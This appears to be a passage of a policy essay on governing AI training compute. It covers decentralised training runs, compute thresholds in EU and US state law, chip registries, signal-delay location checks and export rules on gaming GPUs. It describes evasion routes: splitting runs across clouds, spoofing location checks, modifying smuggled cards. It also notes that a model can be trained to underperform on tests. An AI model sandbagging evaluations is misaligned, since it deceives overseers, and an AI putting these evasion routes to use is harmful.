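The Covenant-72B run probably needed much faster connections than its paper implies. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But one compressed update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. They report that the whole exchange took 70 seconds. The numbers fit if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast.

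Larger models leave cards waiting for a smaller share of the time, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between stages but roughly quadruples the arithmetic. This advantage shrinks if the model also needs more stages, because each text then has to pass through more computers.

#### Unreliable participants

During the Pluralis-8B run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each new machine had to download its part of the model, and the copy was usually out of date by the time it arrived. The machine then spent 400 steps catching up on the parameters and another 100 warming up Adam's running averages before its work counted.

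Failures were worse in Node0-7.5B, where some machines averaged their updates with only 10% of the others. Toth and Oprisa simulated this problem with their own method. Training was almost unharmed when 86% of updates arrived in time, but the loss rose from 1.91 to 2.29 when only 22% did.

Some participants may also cheat by sending random numbers, which take less computation to produce than real updates. In Covenant-72B, a program checked whether samples of the updates improved the model's predictions, and rewarded participants for useful ones. Pluralis checked that each machine was running unmodified software.

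This waiting and recovery lowers utilisation. The contributors' stages in Pluralis-8B ran at about 20% of their peak speed, half the rate of a well-run cluster. That doubles the number of RTX 5090s needed to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days to around 30,600, which would cost about $200 million.

#### Losses as copies multiply

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of their work. Charles, Teston and colleagues measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), using DiLoCo with copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps. Compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, using eight copies raised the loss by 3.9% for a model with 35 million parameters and by 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than with ordinary training.

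Larger models therefore lose less, but a network of home computers would need far more than eight copies. Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times the compute of a centralised run to match it. That is a long extrapolation, but the problem also appeared in the original DiLoCo experiments, where going from eight copies to 64 used eight times as much compute and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

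Pluralis ran into this limit. The last stage of its model was slowing the whole run, but the company decided not to add more machines there because it expected the extra copies to drift apart.

### How far the approach could scale

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, a frontier model from xAI. Covenant-72B has not closed that gap, since its total compute falls within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs.

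Decentralised training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at frontier scale, but doubts that these projects can gather enough chips.

It bases its forecast partly on Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins. At its peak, Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, using around 280,000 GPUs by Kryś and colleagues' count. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Training on the same network would be slower, because it needs much more communication than protein simulation does. At the utilisation Pluralis's contributors achieved, about 58,000 RTX 5090s running continuously would match Folding@home's peak speed.

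The upper end of the forecast comes from Bitcoin, whose network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same amount could pay for an AI site capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but that their training runs will not catch up with the frontier this decade.

The upper figure is weak evidence about gaming cards, because Bitcoin miners buy specialised machines for profit, and a training network that paid as well would probably attract datacenter chips, as Covenant-72B did. Folding@home is better evidence of what people will do with computers they already own.

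### What it means for oversight

Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised training would make AI harder to govern. Scattered computers are harder to find than large datacenters, which makes measures such as cluster reporting harder to apply. A training run with nobody in charge would also be hard to stop, because the other computers carry on when one drops out. Pluralis treats this as a goal, and wants training to slow rather than halt if a government cancels cloud contracts.

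More groups could also produce capable models, especially by adapting existing ones, which needs less communication than pretraining. Kryś and colleagues see benefits in this too, because it could keep a few companies from controlling AI and let people contribute private data to training without handing it over.

Low-communication training changes where the computation happens, but a model still needs just as much of it. Companies with large clusters can use the same methods, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain relevant.

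The public runs also support the reply that coordination on this scale takes a lot of work and is visible. A project that depends on strangers' computers has to advertise for participants, tell them what to install and give them a reason to stay. Pluralis showed the progress of its run and the locations of its contributors on a public website. Covenant-72B coordinated its participants through a public blockchain, which Lidin and colleagues later used to count at least 70 of them. But these projects all wanted publicity, so they are weak evidence of how visible a less open one would be.

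None of them has yet removed the people in charge, either. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that Pluralis-8B was not fully decentralised. Pluralis decided which machines could join and gave them credentials that expired unless it renewed them, and only its own machines did the averaging. A government that wanted to stop the run would have known to contact Pluralis.

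## What training-compute thresholds catch and miss

A training-compute threshold is based on the number of operations, wherever they happen, so in principle it covers a run on scattered home computers as fully as one in a datacenter. In practice, such runs have been too small for this to matter. The European Union's strictest duties for AI models start at 10^25 FLOP, about 320 times the compute used to train Pluralis-8B.

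### The numbers in law

#### The US executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a company had to tell the government about any such model it was training or planning to train, report how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order did not require companies to run these tests, but a company with no results to share would have looked careless.

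As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a replacement.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations matches the most advanced models, and therefore classifies it as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Unlike the US order, the Act mentions only floating-point operations, so training in whole-number arithmetic might not count. Heim and Koessler recommend the broader word "operations" for that reason.

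A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue against the presumption on the grounds that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add lower figures. A model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission describes this as typical of a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, that dataset would contain about 17 trillion tokens.

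Providers of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation.

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

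Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the revoked US order. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). Anyone who trains a model with that much compute must publish basic information about it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries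 or to over $1 billion in damage.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 covers a developer who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. On a plain reading, this leaves out someone who downloads a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it at home.

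New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An early State Senate text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the December version covered only those distilled models whose own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

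The final RAISE Act is much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final definition of a frontier model starts from training compute, as California's does, and the clause on distilled models appears to be gone. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that the heaviest duties fall on large developers, as they do in California.

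### The early breakthroughs against 10^25

None of the results that started modern deep learning comes near any of these thresholds.

| Milestone | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Factor below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDSIA's digit network | 2010 | 10^16 | 1 billion |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 20 million |
| Stanford network, 11.2 billion parameters | 2013 | At most 2 × 10^19 | At least 500,000 |
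| VGG, 16 layers | 2014 | 9 × 10^18 | 1.1 million |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | 1.3–2.2 × 10^19 | 450,000–770,000 |
| Transformer, larger model | 2017 | At most 2.6 × 10^19 | At least 380,000 |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 8 × 10^19 | 125,000 |
| BERT, smaller version | 2018 | At most 3 × 10^20 | At least 33,000 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 10^21 | 10,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 33 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 320 |
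| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 |

Every factor is ten times larger for the American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP. Only GPT-3 and Covenant-72B pass the EU's lower mark of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, and both ran on datacenter chips. A single RTX 5090 at 40% utilisation would take 38 years to reach that mark.

The type of hardware makes no difference here, since the Transformer's run on datacenter chips was also far too small to count.

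### What a compute filter is for

Defenders of thresholds have a more modest aim than detecting new ideas, so the table is not damning. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold as an initial filter that picks out a small number of models for a closer look. Evaluations of those models should then determine what precautions the developer has to take. They compare this with the EU's rules for online platforms, under which a service with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks it creates. Regulators can count users easily and start there, even though a large audience does not prove that a platform is harmful.

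Compute is a convenient basis for thresholds because developers can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can check it from hardware use without seeing the model or its data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues for the similar point that compute is easier to quantify than the other inputs to AI development.

Cost also rises with compute, so small organisations mostly escape the burden. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, assuming a low price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. At $3 an hour and 40% utilisation, the rental would cost about $21 million.

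On this view, a threshold should exclude AlexNet, which sorted photographs into categories and posed no risk of large-scale harm, and the first Transformers, which translated sentences. Heim and Koessler are concerned with the much larger systems that companies build from such designs, and those systems do pass the thresholds. They list GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra among the models that analysts estimate were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

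GPT-4 came out almost six years after the Transformer, so a regulator relying on compute alone would have had no early warning about the Transformer. A lower threshold would not have solved this, because one low enough to catch a similar advance today would also cover anyone who trains a model on a gaming card for a week. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single RTX 5090 can now perform in under six days.

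### The case that compute predicts risk poorly

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute is a bad filter even for large models. Hooker, who ran the AI company Cohere's research lab at the time, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Much of the evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

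These comparisons use parameters, but the laws set thresholds in FLOP. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion, which took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute, a much smaller gap than the one in parameters. The example still supports Hooker's argument, but both models are below every threshold for advanced models, so it provides little evidence about whether a threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses the most capable ones.

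Hooker also points out that lawmakers never justified the choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Two models trained with equal compute are treated the same, even if only one has had safety training. The order's threshold for biological models shows how arbitrary a number can be. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without seeming notably more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

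The counting rules leave gaps too. Hooker asks whether the total for a mixture-of-experts model should include every expert or only the active ones. The choice determines whether DeepSeek-V3 crosses the EU threshold. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them on each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting all of them gives about 6 × 10^25. The smaller figure is the more natural reading, since inactive experts perform no computation.

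#### The defenders' reply

Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They accept much of its premise. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring more risk, but each link is imperfect. They call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and say it should not determine which safety measures a company must ultimately adopt.

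Supporters of compute thresholds mainly argue that compute is hard to fake. With a given set of methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. Benchmark scores are easier to manipulate, because a company can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

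Hooker's examples are compatible with that reply, because a model trained with little compute can beat one trained with much more a year earlier while the best model in the world is still among those trained with the most. I think the defenders of thresholds have the better case for a rule that only triggers reports and tests and aims to catch new capabilities when they first appear. But models below the threshold aren't necessarily safe, and any model trained on a few gaming cards will be below it.

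### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

The EU set its threshold with the models of 2023 in mind. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2.1 to 3 a year, matching a 10^25 FLOP model from early 2023 would take only about 2 to 8 × 10^23 FLOP by late 2026. Around 80 to 280 RTX 5090s could supply that in a year if they were used as efficiently as chips in a good cluster. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress that regulators can adjust for rather than a way of cheating.

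The number of models above a fixed compute threshold keeps growing because companies spend more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. A fixed threshold can catch more models than a small government office can examine and still miss new models as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers.

#### Distillation

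Distillation lets a developer get a strong model with very little training compute, as with s1-32B. The EU would count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but generating the 1,000 worked solutions for s1-32B took very little.

New York's clause on distilled models addressed this gap directly, but its $5 million threshold would not have covered a model trained on a single gaming card. At $3 an hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys enough H100 time for about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 around 900 years.

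#### Work after pretraining

The EU's one-third rule leaves out almost all fine-tuning. The QLoRA chatbot made on one gaming card took at most a forty-thousandth of the original model's training compute. Someone with a single RTX 5090 would have to fine-tune a 10^25 FLOP model for more than 1,200 years to become the provider of the modified model. Fine-tuning can still change a model's behavior, for example by removing its refusals of dangerous requests.

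Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning then took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% for any large model they knew of. Their advice is now outdated because companies use far more compute for reinforcement learning and get many of their gains from it, so California's decision to count reinforcement learning as well looks better.

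#### Compute at run time

None of these laws counts the compute that a finished model uses when it runs. A model can reason at length, or write many answers and choose the best, without adding to its training total. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would.

Heim and Koessler cite the same research and doubt that improvements after pretraining will let a model overtake one trained with hundreds or thousands of times as much compute. Even if run-time methods made a year's training on eight RTX 5090s equivalent to using 20 times as much compute, the total would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, still only 1/27 of 10^25. The run-time loophole therefore matters more for companies just below a threshold than for hobbyists.

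#### Unverified totals

The accuracy of the figures also depends on developers reporting them honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US, under the revoked order, set up an independent technical way to verify them.

Kryś and colleagues describe how a developer could hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller jobs at several cloud companies, a tactic they call compute structuring. Methods such as DiLoCo make it easier to split a run this way. The law would still count the same total compute, but no single cloud company would see that total.

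### Which remedies would reach a gaming card

#### Moving the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local companies. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass 10^25. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions in SB 53.

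Some researchers would adjust the threshold automatically. Hooker suggests tying it to a percentile of the models released each year, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also recommends dynamic thresholds, along with clearer rules for counting FLOP. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. As long as frontier runs keep growing, these rules would raise the threshold further above what a gaming card can do.

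To cover a small developer running eight RTX 5090s for a year, the threshold would have to fall below 1.85 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 1/54 of the 10^24 FLOP above which some proposals would ban training. Renting the same amount of compute on H100s costs about $39,000, so a threshold that low would also cover many university groups and start-ups.

Another option is to count effective compute, which multiplies a run's FLOP by the efficiency gained since some reference date. Measured against 2023 methods, the year-long run on eight cards would count as roughly 2.5 to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, still well below 10^25. Heim and Koessler advise against using the measure in law for now, because researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it and it can only be measured after training.

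#### Testing capabilities

A rule based on what a model can do would, in principle, apply to one made on a gaming card. EU law already allows this, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But the Commission has put off writing the detailed criteria. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites an internal document that lists them among the Commission's lower-priority tasks for the year.

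Regulators would first have to know that the model exists. Compute thresholds require developers to report their own models, and developers can tell before training whether a run will exceed the threshold. But a hobbyist often can't tell before training whether a model will be dangerous, and may be unable to test it afterwards. The Commission can test the model if the hobbyist publishes it, but other people may have copied it by then. Anyone other than the hobbyist might never get to test a model that stays private.

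Tests are also expensive and unreliable. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, and failing to find an ability does not prove the model lacks it. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend testing only models above a compute threshold, which keeps the cost down but again leaves out small developers.

#### Regulating large developers

The $500 million revenue tests in California and New York make the rules depend partly on the company behind a model. This makes sense where the risk depends on how an organisation behaves, such as how well it protects its models or whether it reports accidents. The tests also exempt universities and start-ups below that revenue from the heaviest duties, even if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

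SB 53's coverage depends only partly on the size of the company, though. A company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the framework it must publish covers only models above that threshold. A rich company's capable model can therefore fall outside the framework if it was trained with less compute. A rule covering everything a large developer trains would close that gap and prevent efficiency gains from reducing the law's reach over the biggest companies.

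A training-compute threshold would do nothing about someone with a few gaming cards. California's legislature acknowledged this limit in SB 53, which finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) from a group including Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind ImageNet. The report likewise advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the metrics they use as well as update the numbers.

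Until then, small developers mainly face general law. Heim and Koessler note that criminal law and liability for harm should not depend on training compute, so they would apply to someone with a single card, but only after the harm happens. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators could still treat compute as a sign of how much risk a system poses, which would tend to make a model trained on a gaming card look harmless.

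## Chip registries, export rules and the place of gaming cards

A training-compute threshold relies on developers to count their own operations. A chip registry tracks hardware, so a regulator can use it before training begins. A registry could in principle include gaming cards, but the main published designs leave them out. US export rules, however, have covered the fastest gaming cards since 2023.

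### From the factory to the scrapheap

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a registry that begins at the chip factories, because there are so few of them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen sites could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind used for efficient training. Inspectors could count output there, for example with continuous video of key machines. Other companies then cut the silicon wafers into chips and package them. If any go missing, the last company to hold them is responsible. When a chip reaches its buyer, the registry links the chip's permanent ID to that buyer, and someone has to update the entry whenever the chip is resold or damaged.

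Besides the registry, Shavit proposes that each chip save occasional snapshots of the model it is training, so that inspectors could check the snapshots from a random sample of chips against the developer's records. The registry would have to be complete, because a developer could otherwise hide the chips that did the forbidden training.

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, has a narrower aim. Exporters would report their sales of controlled chips to the US Commerce Department, and owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed one. Every two weeks, officials would pick IDs at random and ask the owners to produce those chips, perhaps by posting them to the nearest US trade office. The deadline would be too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China. The number of inspections needed is

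inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

where S is the number of registered chips, N is the smallest number of missing chips that officials want to detect, and p is the chance of finding at least one of them. With a million chips, 10,000 missing and a 90% chance, the formula gives 229 inspections. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 a year, and CNAS puts the cost of a full programme at around $11 million, mostly for staff.

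Ansari rates chip registries as feasible in the near term, meaning they need engineering work but no new research. No US law requires one yet.

### Checking location by signal delay

A registry records where a chip should be, but the chip may have moved. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, proposes checking with timed messages. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

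D = 200 × T

where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres.

In one example, a server in Osaka contacts a chip in Tokyo. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is within 933 km and cannot be in China. If the chip is in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, which only shows that the chip is within 4,848 km. That result gives officials a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling.

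An owner can easily delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Making it look closer is harder, but a smuggler could lease a private fibre line with a more direct route than the internet offers, or use radio or laser links, which are faster than fibre. Officials could guard against this by basing the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. But the possible area around Osaka would then extend 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai, and the chip in Tokyo would fail the test even though its owner had reported its location truthfully. Brass and Aarne expect the stricter limit to fail truthfully reported chips often, perhaps more than half the time.

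A registry makes cheating harder because a smuggler then needs chips registered near their true location. Stored keys are another weak point, since someone who has the chip may be able to extract them. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead identify each GPU by its hardware characteristics. In small tests, they recognised up to 100% of the GPUs correctly.

Brass and Aarne estimated that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million in total over several years. A higher IAPS estimate, cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both sums are tiny compared with the value of the chips.

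The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking rules before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

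These methods suit datacenters, which have fast connections and run day and night. A home connection that adds 10 milliseconds each way would extend the radius of the possible area by 2,000 km. Gaming computers are also often switched off, so a month without a reply would mean little.

### Why the designs leave gaming cards out

Shavit explicitly excludes gaming cards, partly because their links are slow. Low-communication training has since weakened this argument. Shavit noted in 2023 that large-scale training on consumer cards might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. If it became practical, regulators could, Shavit suggests, search for undeclared datacenters, regulate the high-capacity switches that connect many cards, or require a monitoring processor to be permanently attached to each card.

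Small memory is another reason to leave gaming cards out. The RTX 4060, a popular mid-range card, has 8 GB. By the 16-byte rule, that is enough to train a model with only about half a billion parameters. But memory matters less to someone who only wants to run or adapt a finished model.

The most durable reason to leave gaming cards out of a chip registry is that private individuals own them. Shavit writes that enforcing rules on small-scale training would require "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", and rejects this on ethical grounds. Datacenter companies already keep track of their equipment and can handle occasional inspections. If a registry covers only their chips, training runs small enough for unregistered hardware go undetected.

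The other proposals cover gaming cards in less detail. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, which would exempt nearly all gamers. Brass and Aarne assume the chips are in datacenters, and Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms also focuses on datacenter hardware.

### Export rules that already reach gaming cards

In October 2023 the US tightened its limits on chip sales to China. The rules give each chip a score called total processing performance:

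score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The calculation uses whichever number format gives the highest score and excludes any speedup from sparsity. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is subject to control even if its maker sells it for games. The RTX 4090 performs about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores 5,285. The RTX 5090 performs 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations a second and scores 6,704. The H100, by comparison, scores 15,832.

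Products designed or marketed for datacenters face stricter limits, which also depend on performance per square millimetre of chip. A gaming card that scores 4,700 can therefore be exported to China freely when a server card with the same chip cannot. The 2023 rules also created an exception that lets exporters ship gaming products scoring above 4,800 if they notify the Commerce Department first, though the department can still require a licence.

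Nvidia responded by designing cards that stay under the export limit. The RTX 4090 D has 11% fewer cores than the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 D keeps all the cores of the RTX 5090, but its advertised AI speed is 29% lower.

| Chip | Export score | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth plus fastest link (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 | 1,008 | 1,072 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 24 | 1,008 | 1,072 |
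| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 | 1,792 | 1,920 |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 | 1,792 | 1,920 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 24 | 1,344 | 1,472 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 4,900 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 | 3,350 | 4,250 |

The score leaves out memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast a chip can run a finished language model. The H20, a datacenter chip Nvidia made for China, scores half as much as an RTX 5090 D but has more than twice the memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told chipmakers that they also needed licences for chips with high bandwidth. Press reports put the limits at 1,400 GB/s for memory alone and 1,700 GB/s for memory and links together. The RTX 5090 D exceeded both limits, and that August Nvidia released the V2, with less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s.

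The Senate Banking Committee's text of the proposed GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have put the combined bandwidth limit of 1,700 GB/s into law. Under that test, the original RTX 5090 D counts as an advanced chip but the RTX 4090 does not, even though the 4090 has a higher processing speed.

### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

The controls did not keep gaming cards out of Chinese AI servers. In November 2023, Tom's Hardware and other hardware sites reported that workshops in China were dismantling RTX 4090s and moving the graphics chip and memory to a new circuit board with a slimmer cooler. The original cooler takes up more than three slots and blows much of its hot air into the case. The replacement takes up two slots and blows the air out of the back, so a server can hold eight cards side by side.

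Other workshops also doubled the memory from 24 GB to 48 GB. In 2025 the hardware reviewers at Gamers Nexus filmed a Chinese repair shop that did this. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, the change raises the largest model the card can train from 1.5 billion parameters to 3 billion, but doesn't affect its speed or export score.

These cases show that gaming cards can be modified for server use with a soldering iron. They don't show how many cards Chinese companies use this way or what they train on them. Nobody has published a reliable count, and much of the demand probably comes from people who want to run models cheaply.

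### The bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country. It is one of three chip bills lawmakers have considered adding to this year's defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

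The Senate bill as introduced (available from GovInfo) defines its scope by export class. It covers chips in class 3A090, the source of the 4,800 threshold, and computers and other products in the related class 4A090. On a plain reading, this includes the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 but not the cut-down cards Nvidia made for China. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee would let the Commerce Department narrow the definition to products marketed for AI datacenters. If the final law includes that power, officials could exempt every gaming card, even a rebuilt RTX 4090, because Nvidia originally marketed it for gaming.

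Even without an exemption, coverage would be incomplete, because the duty applies only to chips that are exported or transferred abroad. Nvidia could leave the mechanism out of cards meant for American shops, and smugglers could buy those.

Several of the bill's requirements are also weaker than they sound. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets officials choose between timed signals, site audits and other methods. The audits need only be "periodic", which could give owners time to hide what they have done. The first mechanisms would be due a year after the law takes effect, instead of 180 days as in the original bill. The bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which would amount to a registry.

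The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Blackwell generation includes the RTX 5090, so it is unclear from the name alone whether the ban covers gaming cards. Faisal reports that the US still allows sales of the older H200 case by case. The H200 has the same export score as the H100, so a ban on chips faster than the H200 would not cover the RTX 5090.

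### How much computing power gamers own

Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics industry, counted roughly 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024, most of them for games. If each was as fast as an RTX 4060, which performs about 30 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, their combined speed was

(35 × 10^6) × 30 / 989 ≈ 1.1 million H100-equivalents

The true figure could easily be double or half this estimate, because the mix of models is uncertain. The estimate also leaves out laptops.

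Gaming cards added up to a large amount of computing power until recently. CNAS cites a report that Nvidia would ship around 550,000 H100s in 2023, so the gaming cards sold in a year may then have had more combined speed than the H100s. Datacenter chips now have far more. Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. Five years of gaming-card sales at the 2024 rate would come to about 5 million H100-equivalents, which is probably too high because older cards are slower.

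Gaming cards provide a substantial share of the world's computing power, but that share is spread over more than a hundred million machines. A registry of datacenter chips would cover most of the world's computing power and nearly all the hardware that can train large models efficiently.

One proposal would begin to regulate clusters at 16 H100-equivalents. Reaching that level would take 76 RTX 5090s, the fastest gaming cards, at 0.21 H100-equivalents each. They would cost about $490,000 at the November price of $6,500 per card, and at 575 watts each they would draw 44 kilowatts, about as much as 35 average American homes. If a law used the export score instead, only 38 cards would reach the same level, because that score counts the cards' low-precision arithmetic, which is less useful in training.

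### Comparing three designs

| What the registry lists | Gaming cards covered | Who reports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacenter chips only | None | Chipmakers and datacenter owners | Gaming cards in any number |
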